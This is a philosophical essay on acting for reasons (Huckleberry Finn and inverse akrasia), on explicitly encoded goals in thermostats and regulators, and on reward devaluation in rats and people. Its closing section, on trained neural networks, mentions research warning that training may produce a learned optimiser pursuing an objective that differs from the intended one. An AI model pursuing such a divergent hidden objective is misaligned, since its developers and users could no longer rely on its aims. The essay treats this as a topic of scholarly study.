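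Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck acts on more than a feeling. As he talks with Jim, who shares his language, knowledge and superstitions, Huck takes in evidence that Jim is a person like himself. He never reflects on this evidence, but it changes how he behaves. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would consider unthinkable. According to Arpaly, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes betraying him wrong. Huck therefore acts for a good moral reason, although the belief that he is acting rightly isn't "anywhere in his head". Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, and it is inverse when the act is right and the judgement is wrong.

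In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton compares Arpaly's Huck to patients with blindsight, who can avoid obstacles they are apparently unaware of seeing. He doubts that Twain's Huck is like this. On a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain introduced the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". He also added a line in which Huck, paddling away from the raft, says "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck has no settled opinion about what is right when he lies, he isn't acting against one. Holton thinks that Huck was torn, and that his loyalty to Jim already seemed moral to him.

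The added line is good evidence of how Twain understood Huck a decade later. But in the novel, Huck says after the lie that he "knowed very well I had done wrong". Holton suggests that Huck means only what his conscience calls wrong. Clarke's *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020) challenges both Bennett's and Arpaly's conclusions, and gives weight to the closing chapters, in which Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous manipulation of Jim.

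Arpaly replies to such criticism that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant. Julia Markovits, who also uses the example, says it is enough that such a person is psychologically imaginable. This reply is fair if the question is whether every agent must represent a norm to be moved by it, since one possible exception would refute that claim. Holton accepts that moral blindsight is possible but gives two reasons to expect it to be rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone moved by a good reason will usually notice it. Also, feeling sympathy for someone tends to make us believe we ought to help, much as seeing something tends to make us believe it is there. Arpaly's Huck may therefore be unusual, but his case helps separate two things that an agent might represent.

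### The reason and its status as a reason

Jim's being a person is a reason not to betray him. Huck could represent this fact, and he could also represent its status as a reason, by thinking that it counts against turning Jim in. Arpaly's Huck does only the first. We can therefore distinguish two requirements:

- Strong requirement: an agent acts for a reason only if she represents the fact that is the reason and represents it as a reason.
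- Weak requirement: an agent acts for a reason only if she represents the fact that is the reason.

The strong requirement is the representation requirement applied to reasons, because representing a fact as counting against an act means representing a standard for what to do. Arpaly's Huck is a counterexample to the strong requirement. He satisfies the weak requirement, since he is aware that Jim is a person, even if he would never say so.

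An agent can represent a fact without thinking about it at the time. Markovits cites Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River after both engines lost thrust. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking specifically about the passengers. He certainly knew they were there, which is enough to meet the weak requirement.

The strong requirement also has a less demanding form. Schlosser observes that we usually reason with reasons, not about them. When Pete sees thick clouds and takes an umbrella, he is unlikely to think that the clouds favour taking it. Schlosser proposes that taking something as a reason is, to a first approximation, being disposed to mention it when asked what justifies the action. Pete would mention the clouds. But Huck, if asked to justify his lie, would presumably say that he couldn't, and that he hadn't had "the spunk of a rabbit", so he is a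 counterexample to this version too.

Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, discusses an example that challenges the weak requirement. Nate loves surprise parties in his honour but hates them when they don't surprise him. One is waiting for him in the living room, which gives him a reason to go in, but he would no longer have that reason if he knew about the party. Sinclair adds a friend, LeTrain, whose judgement Nate trusts and who tells him that he has a reason to go into the living room, without saying what it is. Nate goes in, and Sinclair argues that he acts for the reason that the party is waiting. Nate is the reverse of Huck, because he believes that he has a reason but does not know which fact it is.

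One might reply that Nate's reason is LeTrain's advice. Sinclair answers that if LeTrain had been mistaken and Nate had found only a half-eaten pizza, Nate would say there had been no reason to go in. Even if Sinclair is right, the party influences Nate only because LeTrain knows about it. A defender of the weak requirement could revise it to require that someone whose judgement the agent relies on represent the fact. That would be a significant concession, because the representation that matters would then be outside the agent, as it is outside the arrow when an archer aims it.

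### How a response differs from luck

Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit always leads to right action. Kant's self-interested merchant would then always act rightly, but his doing so would still seem accidental, because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

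We can test whether Huck was responding to Jim's being a person by asking what he would have done if that reason had been absent and everything else had been as similar as possible. Suppose his companion on the raft had been Miss Watson's runaway hound, that he had grown fond of it, that it whined when he paddled away, and that two men asked whether he had seen it. If he would have lied to keep the hound, fondness for a companion may be enough to explain why he lied to protect Jim. If he would have given it up, Jim's being a person probably made the difference.

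We can also keep the reason and change the rest. Suppose the runaway had been a surly stranger who had never called Huck his friend. If Huck would have betrayed the stranger, then friendship or flattery probably moved him more than the fact that Jim was a person. We can't tell from the episode what Huck would have done in either situation, which helps explain why philosophers can read it so differently.

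This test provides evidence about what moved Huck, but it does not define acting for a reason because, as Sinclair notes, such dependence cannot be sufficient. Suppose a ferryman sounds his horn whenever he sees slave hunters threatening a person, and the noise startles Huck into saying "white" when he meant to tell the truth. Huck's answer then depends on Jim's being a person, but only the ferryman has responded to that fact. For Huck to respond to it, the dependence has to involve his own awareness of Jim.

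The dependence is not necessary either. Suppose Huck was so afraid of the two men that he would have lied even if he had not cared about Jim. His concern for Jim could still be what made him lie, with his fear only a backup.

### Silverstein's argument and two ways out

Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, sets out an argument for the strong requirement, which he goes on to reject. It has two premises:

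1. To act for a reason, an agent must respond to its force as a reason, and not only to the fact that is the reason.
2. An agent can respond to that force only by taking the fact to be a reason, which involves representing it as one.

To support the first premise, Silverstein describes a man with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and immediately sprints to the nearest exit. The alarm is a reason to leave, and he leaves because of it. But in his panic he does not register that the alarm counts in favour of leaving, so we attribute his flight to his fear and not simply to him. The second premise gives the obvious explanation of what is missing in his case.

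The example challenges Arpaly because Huck and the panicked man both represent a fact that is a reason, but neither represents it as a reason. If the panicked man doesn't act for a reason, it is hard to see why Huck does. The counterfactual test suggests an answer. The alarm is a reason to leave because it indicates a fire that the man can escape by leaving. If a voice announced that it was only a drill, or that the fire was on the stairs ahead, a calm person would stop, but the panicked man might run on. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's reluctance is more discriminating because it depends on the feature of Jim that makes betraying him wrong.

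Kieran Setiya rejects the first premise. He imagines a man running out of his burning house in his underwear. When someone reminds him that his family is trapped inside, the man agrees that the danger is no reason for him to flee, but says it is still the reason for which he is fleeing. Setiya thinks the man's statement explains what he is doing without justifying it. On this view, being able to act for a reason is different from being able to be guided by a justification.

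Silverstein objects that the ability to act for reasons and the ability to respond to justifications always seem to occur together. We can sensibly criticise every creature we know of that can act for reasons when it acts for bad ones. He thinks this criticism makes sense only if the creature can respond to how good or bad its reasons are. Setiya can explain part of the connection, since someone who doesn't know what his reasons are can't stop himself from acting on bad ones. But this doesn't explain why everyone who can act for reasons can also respond to justifications.

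Silverstein is right to ask for an explanation, but he admits he cannot prove that an agent with only the first ability is impossible. Young children may come close to being such agents. A two-year-old might hide a toy because her brother wants it, at an age when it makes little sense to criticise her for having a bad reason.

Silverstein prefers to reject the second premise, following David Velleman. Someone can have thoughts about Superman while knowing him only as Clark Kent. Similarly, Velleman thinks an agent can respond to the force of a reason under another description, without using the concept of a reason. He proposes that the agent sees how the relevant fact would help to explain the action. But thoughts about Clark Kent are about Superman only because the two are the same person. Silverstein argues that Velleman's proposal likewise works only if a reason's force and its explanatory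 relevance are the same property. If they were different properties that always occurred together, an agent could respond to one without responding to the other.

This would be a reductive account of reasons, one that identifies their force with something we can describe without words such as "ought". Silverstein concludes that the following three claims cannot all be true:

- People sometimes act for a reason without taking it to justify what they do.
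- Acting for a reason requires responding to its apparent force as a reason.
- Nothing that we can describe in non-normative terms is identical to that force.

He is most confident of the first claim. He says he often acts against his own judgement, and can keep deliberating about what to do after deciding what he has most reason to do. Setiya gives up the second claim, and Silverstein the third.

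Arpaly's account suggests a more modest way to give up the second claim. Huck responds to the feature that makes helping Jim right, and perhaps he need not also respond to a separate property of "force". Silverstein would answer that Huck, like the man who panics, is then responding to a fact that merely happens to be a reason. But we have already seen that Huck and the man differ in how their behaviour would change with the circumstances.

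Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, suggests that a person can weigh reasons without having beliefs about reasons and their weights, because weighing may consist in how the person's preferences change. If I learn that I can't keep a promise, I may still prefer to keep it if it turns out that I can. If I learn that keeping it would be disastrous, I should lose that conditional preference too. The weight of each consideration is then part of how my preferences change, and I don't need a mental state that represents that weight.

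This account would also cover quick actions, such as a driver braking almost automatically when a child runs into the road, which Paakkunainen counts as acting on a reason. The account could cover bad reasons too, if the driver's preferences gave weight to a fact that does not deserve it. Silverstein rejects theories on which only the real force of a reason influences us, because a bad reason has no real force.

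### The Kantian reply

Many Kantians think that an action belongs to an agent only if she chooses it on principle. Christine Korsgaard, quoted by Silverstein, writes that we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing according to principles of practical reason. On this view, if Huck simply finds that he can't say the words, he has not really chosen to protect Jim. Something in him has prevented him from betraying Jim, much as fear drives the panicked man from the building.

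Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that deliberation can't be the source of all action for reasons, because deliberation is itself something we do for reasons. For example, you might stop to think about a job offer because the decision is important and you have until Friday to answer. If we had to deliberate before doing anything for a reason, we would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on, in a regress like Lewis Carroll's. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that other processes, which are neither deliberate nor voluntary, must allow us to think and act for reasons. Once we accept that such processes exist, we can recognise that they are everywhere and that deliberation is a useful tool we sometimes use.

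This is a strong argument against the view that every action for a reason depends on an act of reflection. It is less effective against the strong requirement, because representing something as a reason need not be an act. Schlosser thinks it is usually a state or event, like most of our judgements, which we form without setting out to. A Kantian could therefore require Huck to see Jim's personhood as a reason without requiring him to stop and think about it.

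Muñoz (2017) argues that there are counterexamples to a related requirement, which he attributes to both Korsgaard and Donald Davidson, that people act for the sake of a goal only if they accept that goal. Arpaly's Huck looks like a counterexample, since he protects Jim while believing that he shouldn't.

*Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) offers another Kantian response, arguing that Huck does act from duty because he is implicitly committed to Kant's principle of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. The difficulty is explaining what this implicit commitment is. If it is only a readiness to treat people as people, Arpaly can agree that Huck has it, and he need not represent any duty to have it. If it is a hidden belief about his duty, we would want evidence for it besides the action it is supposed to explain, especially since Huck says the opposite.

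### Whether Huck deserves praise

Much of the literature on Huck is about moral worth, or how far an action speaks well of the person who does it. Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the deeper their concern. She illustrates depth with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who suffered attacks of compassion for the regime's victims but overcame them fairly easily. If he had once been so tired that he gave in and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he might have acted for the same reason as Huck, but his concern would have been much shallower.

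Markovits also thinks that moral worth depends on acting for the reasons that make an action right. Sliwa (2016) argues instead that a morally worthy action requires both a de dicto desire to do what is right and knowledge that the action is right. Arpaly's Huck does not meet this requirement, because he doesn't know that he is acting rightly.

Another of Arpaly's examples shows why Sliwa needs to require that agents know they are acting rightly. Ron, an extremist, wants to kill Tamara but refrains because he wants to do what is right. He believes that killing is not generally wrong, but that it is wrong for him to kill a fellow Jew. He reaches the right conclusion for a morally irrelevant reason, and he would have killed Tamara if she had not been Jewish. Sliwa can say that Ron does not know he is acting rightly, since his belief rests on a racist principle. The example shows that wanting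 to do what is right is not enough for moral worth, but it does not show that Huck's action can have moral worth without that desire.

Sliwa could be right about praise even if the strong requirement is false. Someone can deny that Huck deserves credit for his lie and still accept that he told it because Jim is a person.

Zoë Johnson King defends the principle that people do something accidentally if they have no idea that they are doing it. Holton explains that this principle would deny Huck this credit. Arpaly's Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so he does it accidentally, and accidental right actions have no moral worth.

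Holton replies with the example of cycling. To turn left without skidding, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they have learned to do it reliably, so it is no accident. The example refutes the general principle. But Holton doesn't think the same thing explains Huck's behaviour, because cyclists make the movement too quickly to notice, whereas Huck notices what he is doing and agonises over it.

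"Accident" can also mean different things. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish whether it is an accident that a particular motive produced the right action from whether it is an accident that this particular person acted rightly. Goebbels's compassion would naturally lead him to spare someone, but it would be something of an accident that he, of all people, acted on it. Arpaly's Huck does well on both counts, since his concern for Jim is strong and is the kind of motive that leads people to help. *One Desire Too Many* claims that arguments like Johnson King's rest on a misunderstanding of how luck is related to moral worth, and give us no reason to think that virtue requires a desire to do what is right as such.

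Some philosophers try to avoid choosing between the two motives. Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth*, argues for "having it both ways". *From duty for the right reasons* argues that giving up cognitivism makes it much easier to combine acting from duty with acting for the right reasons. If moral judgements are desire-like attitudes, then caring about Jim as a person may not be so different from judging that one ought to help him. But Huck also sincerely judges that he ought to turn Jim in. A non-cognitivist would have to say either that Huck has two conflicting moral attitudes, which is close to Holton's reading, or that only one of these attitudes is a moral judgement.

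## Goals in thermostats, governors and animals

Huck has opinions about right and wrong, whether or not they move him. A thermostat keeps a room near a particular temperature without any such opinions, and we can explain exactly how. We can therefore use it to ask what a system gains by holding its goal in a separate internal state when its construction alone could achieve that goal.

### Two thermostats

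Suppose it is 5 °C outside and a room loses heat faster the warmer it gets. If x is the room's temperature and u is the heat coming from the heater, the temperature changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + 5.

With the heater off, the room cools to 5 and stays there. Here are two thermostats that could control the heater:

- Thermostat A has a dial, which now stands at 20. It supplies four units of heat for every degree by which the room is colder than the dial setting, so u = 4(20 − x).
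- Thermostat B has no dial. It starts from 80 units of heat and takes off four for every degree of room temperature, so u = 80 − 4x.

Multiplying out the bracket shows that the formulas are equivalent. With either thermostat, x′ = 85 − 5x, and the room settles at 17, where the heater supplies the 12 units of heat that the room loses. An observer who watched only the room and the heater could not tell which thermostat was in use.

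The difference appears when an engineer adjusts the two systems. Turning A's dial to 22 makes the room settle at 18.6. To get the same result from B, the engineer has to change the 80 to 88. The 80 is the product of the target, 20, and the strength of the response, four units of heat per degree. If the engineer strengthens A's response by changing the 4 to 9, the room settles at 18.5, closer to the target of 20. The same change in B gives u = 80 − 9x, and the room settles at 8.5. A's goal is explicitly encoded, because one part holds it and an engineer can change that part by itself. B has no such part, since its 80 depends on both the goal and the strength of the response.

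The dial also gives us a reason to say that A's goal is 20 and the room is three degrees too cold. With B, we could just as well say that the goal is 17 and the room meets it.

Still, a dial setting falls far short of representing a norm. Ruth's judgement about the wallet could be mistaken, but a setting can be wrong about how warm the room ought to be only by comparison with what somebody wants. If a child turns the dial to 30, the setting is wrong only because the family prefers 20. In this respect the setting is more like a desire than a judgement, since the room is supposed to change to match it.

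### Governors, marbles and woodpeckers

James Watt's governor kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine sped up, the arms swung upwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed, the arms dropped and the valve opened. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate something without representing anything, and that the mind may be more like a governor than a computer. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor using active inference, a theory that describes organisms as acting on an internal model that predicts what they will sense.

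Bechtel could be right even if the governor has no encoded goal, because the angle of the arms would represent how fast the engine is going, not how fast it ought to go. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of the balls, the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage, so the governor is like Thermostat B. If an engineer added a screw that changed only this speed, the governor would become more like Thermostat A.

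The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland had names for such differences. A goal-achieving system responds to a goal when it reaches it but does not steer towards it. A seed that blows about until it lands on damp soil and then sprouts seems to be an example. A goal-seeking system moves towards an end state that it does not represent, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. A thermostat is a standard example, but only A clearly fits this description. B is goal-seeking, like the marble. The equation x′ = 85 − 5x could also describe a marble sinking slowly through thick oil to the bottom of a bowl. McFarland's distinction is therefore about what is inside a system, and we cannot always draw it by watching what the system does.

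*Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992) contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The pendulum also fits the definition suggested by cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, that a goal-directed system is one that tends to reach or maintain some state. One could add that the system must work to maintain a state that would not otherwise last. This would exclude the pendulum and include the heated room, which would cool to 5 without the heater. But it would also include B, so we cannot use it to tell whether a system encodes its goal.

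*Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989) is a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. According to its summary, McFarland doubted that scientists who study animals need the idea of goal-directed behaviour. His doubt is reasonable if the only evidence for such behaviour is that an animal tends to end up where it is well off. A better test would change the goal and nothing else, as an engineer does by turning a dial.

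### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Some theorems seem to show that a system must represent something to control its surroundings well. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They claimed that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

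Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the proof establishes little, because a regulator counts as a "model" if it simply takes one definite action in each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another when the system is in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of them is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. Several actions might produce that outcome, but choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators takes the same action whenever the system is in a given state.

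A regulator that copied the state of the system would meet this definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator that did the same thing in every state could also meet it. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes such premises as very unlikely to hold outside theory.

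The theorem also defines success oddly. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them would work only some of the time, whereas doing nothing would make the result certain, so the theorem would favour doing nothing. By the same standard, a broken heater that left a room at 5 degrees all winter would be an excellent regulator. Another commenter replied that "good regulator" means good at keeping things regular, not good at producing good results. That is a fair defence of the wording, but it means the theorem is not about reaching any particular goal.

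Wentworth also offers a repair. Suppose an assistant reads a barometer and other instruments and can leave only a short note. Later, someone with only the note must decide whether to hang out washing, cover seedlings or sail across a bay. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the note has to record how likely each kind of weather is. Sets of readings that imply different chances of rain must lead to different notes, because some decision will depend on the difference, but sets that imply the same chances should lead to the same note to save space. Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, the information kept must match the probabilities of the system's states given the earlier evidence.

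This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, but the result requires four conditions: the decisions must be the best possible, the information must arrive in stages, storing it must carry a penalty, and later information must be able to pose enough different problems. Neither thermostat needs to store anything for later, so the result does not apply to them. Even where it does apply, the stored information describes the system's surroundings, not its goal.

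Control theorists have another result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller is to cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, and to go on doing so when the system is slightly different from what its designer expected, it must contain something that can generate disturbances of that kind. Cold weather is a constant disturbance in our example, and neither thermostat cancels it completely, since the room stays at 17. To correct this, an engineer can add a store, w, that keeps accumulating the thermostat's corrections:

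u = 4(20 − x) + w, where w′ = 4(20 − x).

The store stops changing only when the room reaches 20. It then stands at 15, which replaces exactly the heat the room loses when it is 5 outside. If the weather warms to 10, the store falls to 10. It can stand in for a constant disturbance because it keeps its value when no error remains, and its level carries information about the temperature outside.

The engineer can make the same improvement to B by writing 80 − 4x in place of 4(20 − x) in both formulas. Both thermostats now bring the room to 20 and contain the internal model, but only A has a dial. The internal model principle therefore doesn't require an encoded goal. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes an extension to nonlinear systems, for which engineers can build regulators containing an internal model if certain stability and detectability conditions hold.

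Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general theorem by using a weaker definition of "model". An observer first chooses a "good set" of states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A system counts as a good regulator if it and its environment, started in the right way, will stay in good states forever. They show that an observer can then interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as new sensory input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple machines that do their job with no apparent model.

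The observer also supplies the goal, which may be a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about what an organism evolved to do. Virgo and colleagues accept that another observer might attribute different norms to the same system. The original thermostats fail by a standard of 19 to 25 degrees but succeed by one of 15 to 18. The standard can therefore come entirely from outside the system, as it does for the archer's arrow.

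### What a capable agent must know

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one place and then another, and chooses actions that make success likely. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If an action really has probability P of leading from one state to another, anyone who can question the agent can estimate P with an error of at most

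√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent performs perfectly, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. If the agent does only half as well as possible on the longer goals, the error is at most 0.1.

The method is to offer the agent choices between incompatible goals. Imagine a slot machine that pays out on an unknown share of tries. You tell the agent to make 100 tries and either win at most 20 times or win more than 20 times, and to show by its first move which goal it has chosen. You then repeat the offer with other numbers. A competent agent will choose "more than" when the number is low and "at most" when it is high. If it switches at about 30, the machine probably pays out on about 30% of tries. The choices contain this information even if the agent has no separate part that predicts what the machine will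 do.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that the result does not hold for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Such an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the actual probabilities, as long as it knows which action is most likely to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything, agents that act partly at random, and agents less general than the original proof required.

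This is far better evidence for a model than Conant and Ashby's theorem, because a regulator that did the same thing in every state would fail the test. But Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also assumes the goal instead of proving that the agent encodes one. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their method works out the model from a policy and a goal. In their setting, the agent receives each goal explicitly. An agent with a single built-in goal might know a great deal about the world and still have that goal spread through its way of choosing, as B does. Inferring a goal from behaviour would not distinguish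 A from B, because they behave identically.

### Making the reward unpleasant

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know how to get it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because food followed pressing in the past, in which case the rat need not represent the food at all.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate these explanations. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed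 less than the others.

All the rats had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. Because no food came during the main test, the rats could not have learned then that pressing the lever now led to food they disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

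De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) say in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal passes this test only if it knows that the act produces the outcome and uses the outcome's current value in deciding what to do. Changing the food's value is like turning A's dial, since the experimenter changes one thing and the behaviour changes to match. This is good evidence that the rat has an explicitly encoded goal, and answers McFarland's doubt, which watching the rat press could not do.

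The encoded value can also be out of date. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained rats when they were hungry and tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed noticeably less only if they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. It seems that a rat has to learn how good a food is when it is not hungry, and does not simply go by its current hunger. A rat without this experience is apparently mistaken about how much it would enjoy the pellets. So the rat's state can be wrong in a way that the dial's setting cannot. But it is wrong about how rewarding the food would be, which is not a judgement about what the rat ought to do.

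### A learner that stores values and one that plans

Two simple computer learners show what the test detects. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the rat's task as a small decision problem, in which pressing the lever and then going to the food tray brings a reward of 1, or −1 after the food has become poisonous. For simplicity, we will treat pressing the lever and collecting the food as one act, and give doing nothing a value of 0.

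The stored-value learner remembers only how well each act has turned out. After training, it gives pressing the lever a value of 1. The planner remembers that pressing the lever produces a pellet and, separately, that a pellet is worth 1. Both press the lever. Now suppose each eats pellets away from the lever and becomes ill.

| | Stored-value learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Pressing is worth 1 | Pressing produces a pellet; a pellet is worth 1 |
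| After illness away from the lever | Pressing is worth 1 | Pressing produces a pellet; a pellet is worth −1 |
| On returning to the lever | Presses | Does not press |

The stored-value learner keeps pressing because the illness did not follow a press, so the value it stores for pressing has not changed. Researchers call this kind of learning "model-free" and the planner's kind "model-based".

The test must take place without food, or an observer might mistake a stored-value learner for a planner. Suppose the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If pressing produces nothing, the value falls from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, whether or not the pellets are still good, so the learner would show no difference between Adams and Dickinson's groups. If the test did provide the bad pellets, the first would lower the value from 1 to 0.8, and after seven it would be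 slightly below zero. The learner would then stop pressing without ever having represented a pellet.

The planner needs both a model of the world and a value for the outcome. An experimenter can change the value by poisoning the pellets, which leaves the model correct, or make the model wrong by disconnecting the lever from the food supply, which leaves the value unchanged. The theorems about regulators and capable agents concern the model, while the devaluation test also shows whether the outcome's value affects what the agent does.

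Food also explains why the stored-value learner presses, but only through past rewards, which the learner no longer represents. Similarly, past corrections can explain how a child reasons.

### Habits in rats and people

The same act may shift from one kind of control to the other. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Christopher Adams in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food had become unpleasant. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats with much more training keep pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, and the usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the lever and the response until the rat no longer needs to consider the outcome.

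This overtraining effect is less dependable than textbook accounts suggest, even in rats. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a contrary result from Colwill and Triola (2002). In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still responded less when they had drunk some beforehand. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports no evidence of habit after extended training on a sequence of five responses.

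A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the effect in people. Its 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, over either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who trained for three days carried on as before.

De Wit and colleagues failed to find the effect in five experiments with 304 participants altogether. In one of them, students pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students it could no longer shock them. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 74 percentage points on average, and responses to the other signal by only 2. These changes did not differ significantly between students who had practised 33 times with each signal and those who had practised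 twice. Two further experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure. In one, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both groups reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by similar amounts.

Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average. They also suggest that healthy adults may have acquired habits in these experiments but overridden them. Both suggestions are plausible. The results show that people can repeat an act thousands of times and still adjust it to what they now want, but not that people lack habits.

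Later researchers repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of extra training, but many of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after a single day. Some concluded that habits can form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still had a goal, perhaps saving snacks for later or relieving boredom. The team therefore used money in place of food, and made one outcome cost participants money after training. Among 107 students, extra training still made no difference, and most participants adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

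A person who stops pressing has probably taken the outcome into account, but one who continues may be acting from habit or pursuing a goal the experimenter has overlooked.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed what responding led to without changing the value of the reward. At first, participants could win coins only by responding. Later they had a 60% chance of coins if they responded and a 90% chance if they did not. In three experiments, responses that people had practised four times as much were no harder to give up.

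Other methods have had more success. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but excluded between about 30% and 50% of participants. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made people less sensitive to a loss of value. In an exploratory analysis, it also found that people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed, not more habitual. The stored-value learner shows how an act could continue after its outcome has lost its value, but human habits may not work that way.

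## Whether trained networks encode their goals

An engineer who builds a thermostat decides whether to give it a dial for setting the temperature, but nobody decides whether a neural network will have a part that represents its goal. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose what to reward, and a training procedure adjusts the weights. Afterwards, even the engineers may not know whether any part of the network represents a goal, or whether it is the goal they intended.

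### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, a separate program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely. Suppose a simulated mouse has a single weight, w, and turns right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

At first w is 0 and p, the probability that the mouse turns right, is 0.5. One standard training rule, with its step size set to 1, adds the reward times (1 − p) to w whenever the mouse turns right. If cheese on the right gives a reward of 1, the first right turn raises w to 0.5 and p to 0.62, and the second raises them to 0.88 and 0.71. The reward determines how much w changes, but the mouse keeps no record of the reward or the cheese. It has only become more likely to turn right, and would remain so if someone moved the cheese to the left.

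A larger network could detect the cheese and learn to follow it. But if the cheese is always on the right during training, following the cheese and turning right earn the same reward, so the rewards alone do not determine which one the network learns.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which searches among possible actions for those that do best by some objective it represents. That objective could differ from the one used in training, much as people's aims differ from the reproductive success that evolution selected for. The researchers did not assume that every successful system works this way, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it.

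Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) argued against assuming that a trained agent will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) restates his point that a model can keep earning high reward without representing the concept of reward.

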